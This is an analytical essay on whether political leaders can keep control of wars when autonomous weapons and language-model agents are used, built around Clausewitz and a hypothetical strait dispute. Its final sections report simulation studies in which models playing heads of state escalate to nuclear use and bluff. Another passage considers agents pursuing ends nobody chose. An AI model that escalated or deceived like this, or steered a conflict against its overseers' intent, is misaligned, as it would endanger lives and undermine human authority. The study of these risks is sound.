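# Political purpose and autonomous machines in war

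## How politics governs war, and what can be handed to a machine

War is organised violence for a political end. A government, or a group that hopes to become one, fights to move a border, force a treaty or change how another government behaves. Armed forces have begun to pass parts of this work to machines. Some weapons find and attack targets by themselves after a person switches them on, and some software ranks targets or drafts plans for officers. The newest systems use large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text) and can work in steps towards a goal given in ordinary words. Whether political leaders still govern a war fought this way depends on which part of the work the machine does.

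### Clausewitz on ends, aims, logic and grammar

Most of the vocabulary comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon and died in 1831 with his main book, *On War*, unfinished. He defined war as an act of force to make an enemy do one's will. He distinguished the *Zweck*, the political end a government fights to bring about, from the *Ziel*, the military aim its forces fight to achieve as a step towards that end. English readers can easily miss the difference because James John Graham's 1873 translation uses "object" for both in a chapter title. Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 shows why the distinction matters. He took Moscow, but the Tsar refused to make peace, and in Clausewitz's view the city was worth nothing to Napoleon without peace.

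In the abstract, war has no stopping point. Each side has reason to use more force than the other, and each must fear destruction until it has disarmed the other, so both keep increasing their effort. Clausewitz derived this as the pure concept of war and then explained why hardly any war looks like it. States know something about each other before they fight. No single blow decides the war, so both sides hold something back and watch. The loser can hope to undo the result later by political means. Leaders therefore work from probabilities, and the political end again sets the scale of effort. A government that wants a small concession will fight a small war for it, and its enemy will usually reason in much the same way. Book 8 adds that a state contains many people with interests of their own, and few of them follow the case for all-out war to its conclusion.

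Friction, Clausewitz's word for everything that makes simple tasks hard in practice, also holds war back. Fog keeps a report from reaching the commander, rain keeps a battalion on the march for eight hours instead of three, and tired or frightened people cause delays. Governments would like less friction because it spoils their plans, but by slowing the violence it can also give them time to reconsider. A machine that doesn't tire would reduce both effects somewhat, though software faults and jammed radio links would add some friction back.

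The best-known line in the book describes war as "merely the continuation of policy by other means", in the standard English translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret. Clausewitz meant that governments go on bargaining with each other during a war, with battles in place of diplomatic notes. He compared war to a language for political thoughts and added, "Its grammar, indeed, may be its own, but not its logic." Grammar covers how fighting works, such as how to supply an army or why trenches and machine guns favoured the defender in 1914. Logic is the government's purpose in fighting, and a general can follow every rule of the grammar and win a battle that does nothing to achieve it.

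*Logic and Grammar*, a student essay by Saunders at the Australian War College, adds two points from the historian Hew Strachan. Strachan holds that even strategy belongs to the grammar. If he is right, a machine's ability to out-plan every living general would not show whether it could supply the logic. He also points out that the German *Politik* means both "policy", a course of action that an authority pursues, and "politics", the wider contest of parties, interests and allies that produces policies. A cabinet can give a subordinate a policy in a written sentence but can't convey the politics that way, and a subordinate who meets a case the sentence doesn't cover has to know some of the politics to guess what the cabinet would want.

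Not every soldier accepted that war should be subordinate to policy. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the wars of German unification, held that policy must "never interfere in the conduct of the war itself" (Saunders takes the wording from Friedrich von Bernhardi, a later German general). On Moltke's view, delegating to a machine looks fairly easy, because the government names an aim, hands it over and waits for the result. But if Clausewitz was right, the aim has to stay open to revision during the fighting, and the person or machine pursuing it has to accept correction.

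Saunders sides with Clausewitz and cites the political scientist Jack Snyder, who blamed Germany's over-ambitious attack on France in 1914 on the absence of civilian control over war plans. This is only one case, and it concerns planning a war more than running one, so it only partly answers Moltke. Clausewitz's own argument is stronger. Events in the field change what a government can gain and what it must sacrifice to gain it. A government that is not allowed to intervene until the fighting is over has to stick with demands it made before it knew about these changes.

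The First World War is also a difficult case for Clausewitz. The historian John Keegan saw it as a war of attrition that took lives with little apparent purpose. Saunders replies that governments on both sides pursued political outcomes throughout. Both could be right, since leaders can have a political reason for every order and still sacrifice far more than the goal is worth. It seems safest to treat Clausewitz's account as a standard that governments should meet but often don't. A fair test of a machine would then compare it with how people have actually run wars, including the First World War.

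### From a political end to a single attack

In a note of 1827, Clausewitz distinguished wars to overthrow an enemy from wars to take some frontier districts, either to keep or to bargain with. A hypothetical war over something to bargain with is enough to show how a political aim shapes decisions down to a single shot.

Suppose two coastal countries, Maren and Tolvia, share a strait, and Tolvia has begun to turn back Maren's grain ships. Maren's cabinet wants a treaty that guarantees passage. Sometimes the political end is also the military aim, as when a government wants a province and its army occupies it. A treaty can't be occupied, and in such cases, Clausewitz wrote, a government has to adopt another military aim that will serve the political end and stand for it in the peace talks. Maren's cabinet chooses to seize Sker, a small, garrisoned Tolvian island that it could hand back in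 exchange for the treaty.

| Level | What Maren decides | What someone still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political end | Get a treaty that guarantees passage | Is passage worth a war? |
| Military aim | Take and hold Sker | Would losing Sker make Tolvia sign? |
| Campaign | Cut the island off for a month, then land | Will the garrison weaken before help arrives? |
| Mission | One flotilla closes the harbour approach at night | How can it do so without scaring off neutral trade? |
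| Attack | Fire on one boat at two in the morning | Is this a supply boat, and does sinking it help? |

Each decision rests on a guess that it will serve the one above it. Even a perfect closure of the harbour may not make the garrison surrender, and the garrison's surrender may not make Tolvia sign. When the political aim is vague, everyone further down has to guess at that too. Saunders finds no clear political objectives in most of the campaigns since 2001 that were called a war on terrorism.

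The result of an attack can also change the political aim, and with it the flotilla's orders. Suppose the flotilla sinks a boat that was indeed carrying supplies, and the dead include eleven sailors from Ostrand, a neutral country whose ports Maren's grain trade needs. Ostrand threatens to close its ports, then offers to guarantee passage through the strait if the fighting stops. Maren's cabinet now has a way to get its grain through without fighting. It drops the demand for a treaty on its own terms, gives up the landing on Sker and keeps the blockade only as pressure until talks open. The flotilla is now ordered to turn boats back and to fire only in self-defence.

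Success can expand a war's political aim. If the garrison surrenders in the first week, people in Maren may start to ask why their country should give the island back, and a cabinet that went to war for passage may end up fighting for territory. Clausewitz wrote that the political end has to adapt to the means and may change radically as it does so, though it remains the first consideration.

The boat also tests Clausewitz's concession that political considerations don't decide where to post guards or send patrols, though they count in the plan of a war or campaign, and often of a battle. He also held in Book 1 that policy "will permeate all military operations", as far as their violent nature allows. A night patrol off Sker is routine, but this one brought a third country into the quarrel. The two passages are consistent if most details have no political weight but a few turn out to have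 a great deal, and no one knows in advance which. A government can then leave the details alone only as long as someone close to them can recognise the exception and report it or hold fire. An officer on the flotilla who sees an Ostrand flag may do that even if no order mentions Ostrand. A large part of the question of delegation is whether a machine in the officer's place would do the same.

### Three kinds of system, and the loop

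An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. The US definition is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that a person supervises and can override, according to the text in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

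The American categories depend mainly on what the operator does, and much less on how sophisticated the weapon is. A crude device that picks its own targets counts as autonomous, while a very advanced drone does not if a person picks each target for it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes the definition as functional rather than physical. The wording may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

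Off Sker, an autonomous weapon could be a drone that circles over the harbour approach and fires on any boat that matches its stored description of a supply boat. It takes over the attack and part of the mission, because it determines where to look and when to strike. The officer who launches it chooses the type of boat, the stretch of water and the number of hours, but he doesn't decide whether to attack the particular boat carrying the Ostrand sailors.

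Decision-support systems are software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Maren's navy might have a program that compares radar tracks with port records and ranks the night's boats by suspicion, and the campaign staff might have another that compares landing beaches. Such software can assist people at any level, up to the cabinet. It formally takes over no link of the chain, but it does prepare the choice. If the list shows a boat's cargo and leaves out its crew, the officer who approves the attack does so based on the cargo alone.

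A language-model agent is a large language model with tools and memory, which plans and acts in steps towards a goal. An officer could tell one to close the harbour approach without provoking neutral countries. The agent would break this into tasks, query databases, draft orders for the boats, read the reports that come back and adjust. It could therefore take over a whole mission or the planning of a campaign, and it could draft alternative military aims for the cabinet to choose from. Unlike with the drone, people can give the agent the political end itself, as a sentence. In terms of Strachan's two senses of *Politik*, that sentence gives the agent the policy, but it would have to get the politics from its training or from whatever else people give it to read.

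These kinds overlap. An agent that only drafts orders for officers to sign is decision support. If the navy connects the same agent to armed drones and nobody approves the targets, the combined system meets the functional test for an autonomous weapon system, though no component has changed.

Writers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop: find a target, decide, fire, look at the result, and start again. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to choose or approve each target. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody watches, or nobody could intervene in time.

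Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised one. It also lists related phrases, such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment", that people often use interchangeably, although some concern technical capacity and others military policy. Before the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons directive in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither banned such weapons nor required a human in the loop, and that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy.

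Whether a human is in the loop is a fact about a single attack, so it shows only part of how far politics controls a war. An officer might approve every shot off Sker after software has drawn the patrol zone, written the description of a supply boat and ranked the night's targets. He is in the loop, but perhaps nobody reviewed the choices that put the cabinet's purpose into effect. Alternatively, the cabinet itself might authorise a drone to attack one class of warship for six hours, in waters closed to all other traffic. Nobody is in the loop for any shot, yet the cabinet may be governing its war quite tightly. Judging whether politics still directs the fighting therefore requires looking at every level, from the political purpose to the individual attack.

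### Setting an end, pursuing it, and holding a machine to it

Debates about machines in war often run together three questions that can have different answers.

A program can print the words "demand a treaty", but to set that political end, somebody in Maren had to care enough about passage to kill for it, and to weigh it against the dead, the grain price and the goodwill of Ostrand. Clausewitz thought the highest military judgements needed rare qualities of mind and character, which he called genius. It is an open question whether a machine's output could ever count as such a judgement, or only as advice that becomes an end when people adopt it.

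Pursuing an end that people have set requires more than pursuing an aim. A system that takes Sker ahead of schedule has pursued the aim well. To pursue the end, it would also have to notice when Ostrand's offer makes the island unnecessary, and then stop or ask for new orders. A machine might be able to do this even if it can't set ends itself, just as a conscript in Maren's navy who had no part in choosing the war can still serve its purpose intelligently.

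People can try to hold a machine to a purpose in two ways. They can constrain it beforehand by limiting where, when and what it may attack, testing it before use, and keeping a way to call it back. They can also demand accountability afterwards, which means that someone explains what happened, takes the blame and perhaps pays compensation or goes to prison. Either is possible without the other. A torpedo whose motor cuts out after ten kilometres is firmly constrained but can't be held accountable. Maren's admiral has wide freedom in advance, but he knows the cabinet can dismiss him or put him on trial later, and this also restrains him beforehand. Nobody can assume that the threat of punishment will restrain a machine. Unless it does, people have to build and enforce limits in advance, and any accountability afterwards has to fall on those who made the machine, bought it or sent it out.

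## Can a machine judge what a war is for?

Maren's cabinet went to war because it decided that safe passage for its grain ships was worth a war. People who deny that a machine could have made that decision have three different reasons. Some think machines judge too badly. Others think that nothing matters to a machine, so it has no ends of its own to judge from. Still others think that no machine, however wise, has the right to commit a country to war. A machine with better judgment would weaken the first objection, but it might not answer the other two.

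### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue from the economics of machine learning, following steps they had set out in a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They divide a decision into four parts. Data provide the known facts, prediction uses them to fill in missing ones, judgement settles which outcomes are worth having and what may be sacrificed for them, and action carries out the choice. Machine learning has made prediction cheap, and when a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever is used with it. Armed forces that buy a lot of prediction should therefore need more judgement.

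Applied to the choice of a political end, the case comes roughly to this:

1. Choosing a political end requires judgement, meaning a ranking of possible outcomes by their worth.
2. Machine learning supplies predictions, and predictions don't settle what outcomes are worth.
3. War offers too little reliable data, and too little agreement about goals, for people to write the ranking down in advance and leave the rest to a machine.
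4. So people have to choose the political end.

A fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine shows the difference between prediction and judgement. A targeting system reports, with 98.7 per cent confidence, that a swarm of attack drones has entered NATO airspace over the Baltics, and it recommends shooting them down. The officer on duty hesitates because firing could start a wider war.

Her problem has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that the swarm is real. Holding fire costs *L* if it is real and nothing if it isn't. Firing costs *X* if the swarm is real, because the enemy may retaliate, and *E* if the system has made a mistake. Firing has the lower expected cost when *p*(*L* − *X*) > (1 − *p*)*E*. At 98.7 per cent, she should fire only if a mistaken shot would be less than about 76 times as bad as the net harm that a correct shot prevents. If *X* is as large as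 *L*, she should hold fire however sure the machine is. Better sensors improve *p*. They don't settle how much danger to her own troops a government should accept in order to avoid a wider war. (The costs contain some prediction too, such as how likely the enemy is to retaliate, so a machine could help with part of them.)

When people can state in advance what a machine should do in every case, one judgement can govern thousands of its actions. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is. The table follows their scheme, with examples from Maren's war.

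| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement easy to define | Machines do well: keeping the flotilla in fuel | Automation is risky: picking supply boats out of night traffic |
| Judgement difficult | People and machines work together: interpreting Tolvian radio messages | People do better: deciding whether passage is worth a war |

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, supports the third premise by looking at why AI succeeded in business. Companies share technical standards, courts enforce their contracts, and an online shop repeats nearly the same transaction millions of times. War breaks out where such institutions are weak. The participants lie about their strength, wars are rare, and each differs from the last. Lindsay reviews eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, listed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer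 scientist Tom Mitchell. They include many recorded examples, clear feedback and a problem that doesn't change quickly. He finds almost all of them hard to meet in war. Tolerance for error is easier to meet because commanders accept that some bombs miss, though they can't accept such errors in nuclear operations.

Lindsay also revives the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Parnas pointed out that the software would have to work in its first real battle, against decoys that the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Programmers had been able to repair software in the field in Vietnam, but a missile battle would last only 30 to 90 minutes, too short for repairs. A decision to go to war poses a similar difficulty, because nobody can run the same war repeatedly to find the best answer.

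These are good reasons to distrust an automated war plan, but weaker reasons to think that only people can choose a war's goal, because most of them apply to people too. Maren's ministers have never fought Tolvia over the strait either, and Tolvia also lies to them. Lindsay's best answer is that people notice when a problem has changed and adapt. He was comparing people with the machines he knew in 2023, and the comparison may not hold for later machines.

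The second premise also looks less secure than it did in 2020, when Goldfarb and Lindsay could treat nearly all AI as programs that classify, forecast or play games. Unlike a program that forecasts demand for fuel, a language model can be asked whether passage is worth a war and will answer with reasons. It is still predicting text, but the text ranks outcomes, which is what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgement.

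A model could also learn to predict how a particular cabinet would rank them. This might work for routine choices on which the cabinet has left a long record, such as how long a blockade may delay neutral ships. It would work less well for a decision on war, because ministers often don't know what they want until they have argued about it, so there may be no settled preference to predict beforehand. The machine could still offer its own ranking, but Maren would need a reason to adopt it.

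Several military institutions have published work on Goldfarb and Lindsay's side. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, want AI to complement human judgement, with people accountable for every decision. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, rejects the idea that an army gains its advantage by replacing judgement with faster computation. These works advise on how to build and use such systems but add little evidence about what machines can't do.

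### Abduction, or guessing why the boats stopped

*We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues that no amount of data or computing power will make a machine fit to command, because command and machine learning depend on different kinds of logic. Command requires abduction, which means inferring an explanation from what one observes, while machine learning relies on induction. Hunter and Bowen think neither can replace the other.

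*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classic form of abduction, set out by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Someone observes a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

Suppose Tolvian supply boats have run to Sker on nine nights in a row, and on the tenth night none comes. Induction from the nine nights would have predicted a boat. Deduction draws out what a rule implies, for example that no boats will come if Tolvia has given up the island. Abduction reasons back from the missing boats to a possible cause. Tolvia may have given up the island, found another way to supply the garrison, or started saving the boats for one large convoy. The crews may be on strike. Or the government may have stopped the boats to let Ostrand know that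 it would accept talks.

Any of these would explain the empty sea, and they call for different responses. If Tolvia is signalling to Ostrand, a landing on Sker could wreck the settlement that Maren went to war to get. The Duke of Wellington described this part of a commander's work as guessing what was on the other side of the hill.

Salimi and colleagues divide abduction into producing candidate explanations and choosing among them. An officer can't choose a strike from a list until someone has thought of it, so producing candidates is often the harder part.

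Hunter and Bowen are right that machine learning is inductive in the sense that a model adjusts itself to fit many examples, but how a system learned doesn't determine what it can do afterwards. A doctor also learns from past cases, and can then explain the symptoms of a patient unlike any of them. Language models produce explanations of new situations, and the US government was interested in automating this kind of reasoning well before such models were common. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) describes an American programme that aimed to generate rival interpretations of events from conflicting and possibly deceptive information.

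Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that language models perform abduction. A model picks likely next words, and its output looks like abduction because it learned from human writing, which is full of explanations. They accept that models seem to manage at least a weak form of abduction, proposing a plausible story, but object that a model doesn't check the story against the world unless people connect it to other systems. This matters to a commander insofar as it predicts mistakes. If a model lists the convoy, the strike and the signal to Ostrand, Maren's staff can use the list whether or not the model inferred anything in the philosophers' sense. An agent with access to radar and port records could also do some checking.

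The best evidence for a real weakness concerns how models revise their answers. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models case files on cyberattacks and asked them to name the group responsible. Each file's 15 to 25 pieces of evidence arrived over four to six turns, and the model named a group after every turn. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs, it named the same group every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went the other way. The best model's final answer was right in 44 per cent of its runs, and the figure for all eight models together was about 20 per cent. So in more than half of all runs, the model gave the same wrong name every time.

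The test put the models at somewhat of a disadvantage. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't switch it off. They ran each case once, used another language model to mark the answers, and didn't give the same files to human analysts. The eight models also didn't include the strongest of 2026. So the result doesn't show a permanent limit. The larger models mostly did better than the smaller ones, which looks more like a difference of degree than a divide between two kinds of logic, though larger models may simply remember more about known hacker groups. Still, sticking to a first guess is a serious fault in a machine meant to serve a political end, because if that end has to change during the war, a machine that treats every new report as confirmation of its first guess will detect this too late.

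Hunter and Bowen also raise undecidability, which they call the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no step-by-step procedure gives the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* contains such problems, so no program can work out who will win from every possible position. War is surely no simpler than a card game, but the proof covers every procedure, including one a person works through with pencil and paper. People get by with guesses that are often good enough, and the proof doesn't show that machines can't do the same.

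### Genius outside the rules

Clausewitz's account of genius seems to count against the machine without settling the matter. He denied that anyone could build a model of the art of war for a commander to rely on, because "talent and genius operate outside the rules", a passage Goldfarb and Lindsay quote at the head of their essay. He was arguing against theorists who wanted to reduce command to geometry and supply tables. He still thought genius could be explained. He wrote that what genius does is the best rule, and that theory can do no better than show how and why, which means the rule is drawn from what the great commander has already done.

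This is a strong objection to software that follows a written list of instructions. It has less force against a trained model, because nobody wrote the model as a list of rules, and its makers often can't say why it picks one move over another. Besides intellect, Clausewitz's idea of genius requires the courage to follow a faint light of truth in the dark and to take responsibility for doing so. Even a very good record of guessing right wouldn't show that a machine had this courage or needed any.

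Most commanders and ministers aren't geniuses, though. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". Officials can also misunderstand each other's estimates. Friedman's *War and Chance* recounts how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 plan to land at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba a "fair chance" of success. High officials repeated the phrase as they debated the plan, but the general who drafted it later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. People also invent explanations after the event. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* recalls the officers in Tolstoy's stories, who can't see the battle and later make up accounts that others believe.

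These failures mostly concern facts and probabilities. They are a good reason to let a machine estimate the odds of a landing, and to make ministers state their own estimates in numbers. They don't show that ministers are wrong about what success is worth. Suppose a machine had correctly estimated for Maren's cabinet that the landing on Sker had a 30 per cent chance of success. One minister might accept those odds to keep the country fed, another might refuse them because sailors would drown, and neither would be making an error that a better forecast could correct.

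The argument from capability weakens as machines improve. Its forecasts about particular tasks may prove wrong within a few years, and neither logic nor the economics of prediction guarantees that people will always produce better rankings than machines. Even if machines produced better rankings, it would still be doubtful whether a machine's ranking could be anyone's judgement.

### Whether anything matters to a machine

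Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's sentences back into questions. Users confided in it, which disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding from choosing. A computer can decide, in the sense of following a procedure to a result. Choosing takes judgement, which he thought grows out of a human life, including having a body, a childhood and relationships with other people. He believed an intelligence formed in any other way would remain alien to human concerns. He also argued that, whatever computers can do, people ought not to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

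Kenneth Payne, a political scientist at King's College London, made a related argument about war in *I, Warbot* (2021). He argued that human strategy comes from evolved minds in vulnerable bodies, and that emotions shape both what people want and how they understand their enemies. Because machines have neither such bodies nor emotions, he expected "warbots" to be "incredible combatants, but limited strategists", a line that Lindsay quotes.

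Put together, their case looks like this:

1. To judge what a war is for, one must care about some outcomes for their own sake.
2. People care about outcomes because they have bodies, emotions and a life among other people.
3. Machines have none of these, and they have nothing else that would make them care.
4. So a machine can work out how to reach an end, but it can't judge whether the end is worth a war.

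One reply is to define ends by behaviour. In this functional sense, a system has an end if it keeps steering towards some state as circumstances change. A thermostat barely meets this definition. A language-model agent meets it quite well if Maren has told it to keep the grain moving and it finds new ports when Ostrand closes its own. More capable agents will pursue ends in this sense more persistently and over longer periods, so the flat claim that machines can't have ends will become harder to defend.

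Weizenbaum could answer that the agent merely received its end from an officer, but people also receive their ends, from evolution, parents and country. The difference has to lie in what each can do with an end after receiving it. A conscript on the flotilla might believe in the war, then see the Ostrand sailors drown and conclude that passage isn't worth it. An agent might do something similar if its training had also given it a tendency to avoid deaths. It would weigh the grain against the deaths and perhaps ask for new orders. Weizenbaum and his critics disagree about whether it would be judging or only calculating a trade-off, and it's hard to see how any test of behaviour could decide between them.

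If the functional reply is right and premise 3 is false, political leaders have more to worry about. An agent that has ends in this sense may have some that nobody chose, because training is an imprecise way to instil a purpose. It could then steer a war towards an outcome that neither the cabinet nor its officers wanted.

Payne's point about emotion concerns both skill and having something at stake. Fear helps people notice danger, and someone who has felt humiliation can guess how a humiliated enemy will act. A machine may reach the same guesses another way. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulates nuclear crises in which language models reason about what their opponent believes. But a minister with a daughter in the navy also has a personal reason to count the possible dead carefully, and greater skill wouldn't give a machine any such reason.

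The premise that judging what a war is for requires a personal stake in it seems too strong. Many ministers have no family in the armed forces, and leaders have often sent others to die while running little risk themselves. A cabinet, as an institution, has no nervous system or childhood. If the premise were true, many human governments would be unable to judge what a war is for. It does support a weaker claim, that the people who will suffer from a war should have some part in deciding on it.

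In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser shifted the question from caring to acting for reasons. They argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. They also argue that even if a machine made the same moral choices as a good person, or better ones, its choices would be deficient in one respect, because it wouldn't make them for the right reasons. They compare this with a racist soldier who joins a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group, but kills only those he may legitimately kill. Something still seems wrong with sending him, even though he breaks no rule.

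A machine that is defective in one respect may still be better overall. If the racist soldier somehow spared many bystanders whom his comrades would have killed, a commander might have to send him anyway. A machine also differs from the soldier because it may have no reasons at all. Nobody objects that a torpedo sinks a boat for the wrong reasons, because the reasons belong to the officer who fired it.

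That defence works for a single attack, where the officer's reasons justify using the weapon. It fails if the machine sets the political aim, because no one above it has reasons that could justify the choice. Suppose a machine recommends war over the strait and Maren's cabinet agrees. If the ministers can explain why passage is worth the deaths, they have made the judgement themselves, with the machine as an adviser. If they can say only that the machine is usually right, they are relying on its record, and no one in Maren can justify the war by its purpose.

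A minister can reasonably trust an engineer about a bridge, because the engineer knows facts that the minister doesn't. Deferring to someone else about what is worth killing for is stranger, though perhaps not absurd, since people also take moral advice from friends they admire. Ministers would be more tempted to defer to a more capable machine, but it would give them reasons for a war only if it could explain those reasons well enough for them to accept them as their own.

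### Standing to take a country to war

Even a machine that judged perfectly and for the right reasons might have no right to decide. Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian whose work shaped the just war tradition, held that a just war needs the authority of a ruler, a just cause and a right intention. He gave two reasons why a private person may not start a war, neither of which depends on how well that person judges: he can take his complaint to a superior, and it isn't his place to summon the people to fight.

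A modern version of the argument runs as follows:

1. A decision for war binds people who didn't make it. It orders some of them to fight, and it exposes others to attack.
2. Only those whom a community has authorised, and whom it can hold to account, may bind its members in this way.
3. Being right about a war doesn't by itself give anyone this authority.
4. No community has authorised a machine to decide on war, and none could hold it to account.
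5. So a machine may not decide on war, however well it judges.

Countries put the second premise into practice in different ways. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that parliament must approve armed deployments abroad. The British government can still go to war under powers it inherited from the Crown, but it has usually put major operations to a vote in the House of Commons. David Cameron gave up a planned strike on Syria after losing such a vote in 2013. Plaintiffs have used a version of the argument in lawsuits over automatic nuclear launch.

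The philosopher Cécile Fabre denies that only states and similar bodies can wage a just war, because people whose government persecutes them may have to fight without anyone's authorisation. If she is right, premise 2 is too strict. But her view gives authority to the individuals whose rights are at stake, so a machine would gain it only if it had rights of its own to defend.

Philosophers of authority disagree mainly about the third premise. David Estlund puts the case for it as a question: you might be correct, but what makes you boss? A surgeon who knows best whether someone should have an operation still needs the patient's consent. Joseph Raz held, by contrast, that someone has legitimate authority over people if they would follow their own reasons better by obeying than by deciding for themselves. On that test, a perfect machine judge of war might have authority over everyone. But Raz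 made an exception for matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Marriage is an obvious example. War is plausibly another, because it takes the lives of the people in whose name a government fights, though someone who thinks mainly of the foreign civilians under the bombs, who never had a vote in Maren, may prefer the correct decision.

The most practical objection is that governments delegate authority constantly. Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress let the president use force against whichever nations, organisations or persons he determined had planned or aided the attacks, which left him to decide who the enemy was. Legislatures have even given legal authority to decisions made by software. Australia's Migration Act allows the responsible minister to arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions,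 and treats them as the minister's own. Where no such law applied, a majority of an Australian appeal court held in 2018 that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

The first half of premise 4 is therefore true only until a legislature changes the law. Maren's parliament could pass an act that treats a machine's finding that passage is worth a war as the cabinet's decision. This would make the decision lawful without making the machine answerable. An official who receives delegated power can refuse it, resign, explain herself to a committee and lose her post. The minister who delegated the power can follow her reasoning and revoke the delegation. Parliament could also repeal the act, but it might have to do so within hours and against advice it couldn't evaluate.

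John Locke argued in 1689 that a legislature "cannot transfer the power of making laws to any other hands", because the people only delegated that power to it. By the same reasoning, a cabinet may delegate the choice of harbours, patrols and even military aims, as long as it can still say what they are for and change them, but it must decide for itself whether to start a war.

Right intention is harder to apply. If it means a state of mind, Weizenbaum's doubts apply and a machine may be unable to have one. But nobody can see into a cabinet's mind either, and people usually judge a government's intention by its conduct. If Maren gets its treaty and keeps Sker anyway, the treaty was probably a pretext. A machine could pass this test by stopping when Ostrand guarantees passage, and could do so more reliably than ministers who have an election to win. On this usual reading, right intention gives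 little reason to exclude machines, so the case for excluding them rests mainly on authority.

A more capable machine doesn't weaken the argument from authority, which already assumes a perfect judge, but it can make that authority nominal in practice. Weizenbaum described how, when the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, Pentagon computers turned true reports of the strikes into false ones for officials who weren't in on the secret. Congress kept its constitutional power over war but lacked the facts to use it. A machine could leave a cabinet in a similar position without deceiving anyone, if it selected the intelligence, estimated the odds and drafted the case for war. The ministers would still vote, but after ten years in which the machine had been right and they had been wrong, few would vote against its recommendation.

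## What language models do when they play political leaders

What a language model tends to advise about war will matter if ministers come to rely on it. Researchers have begun to measure this by casting models as heads of government, or as their advisers, in invented crises. The results include many simulated nuclear strikes. Whether the results show a model judging what a war is worth depends largely on how each experiment defined success, a detail missing from most of the headlines.

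The first two studies date from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated conflicts among eight invented countries, with one model playing all eight. They tested five models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and left nuclear weapons off the list of options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of Rivera's models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. It also reports that Lamparth's models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

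### Payne's twenty-one crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads and a cautious young president. Beta had 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader fond of dramatic gestures. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

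Seven scenarios gave the leaders different reasons to fight. In one, allies were watching to see whether the leader would back down, and in another the two countries raced for the last accessible deposits of strategic minerals. In two others, a rising power challenged a declining one. The other three involved a feared nuclear first strike, a plot to overthrow the government and a standoff like the one over Berlin.

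On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then forecast the opponent's next move. Next, it announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight options were concessions, and one returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten involved nuclear weapons. Payne gave every option a number for scoring but described the options to the models only in words, so that they couldn't treat the ladder as an arithmetic problem.

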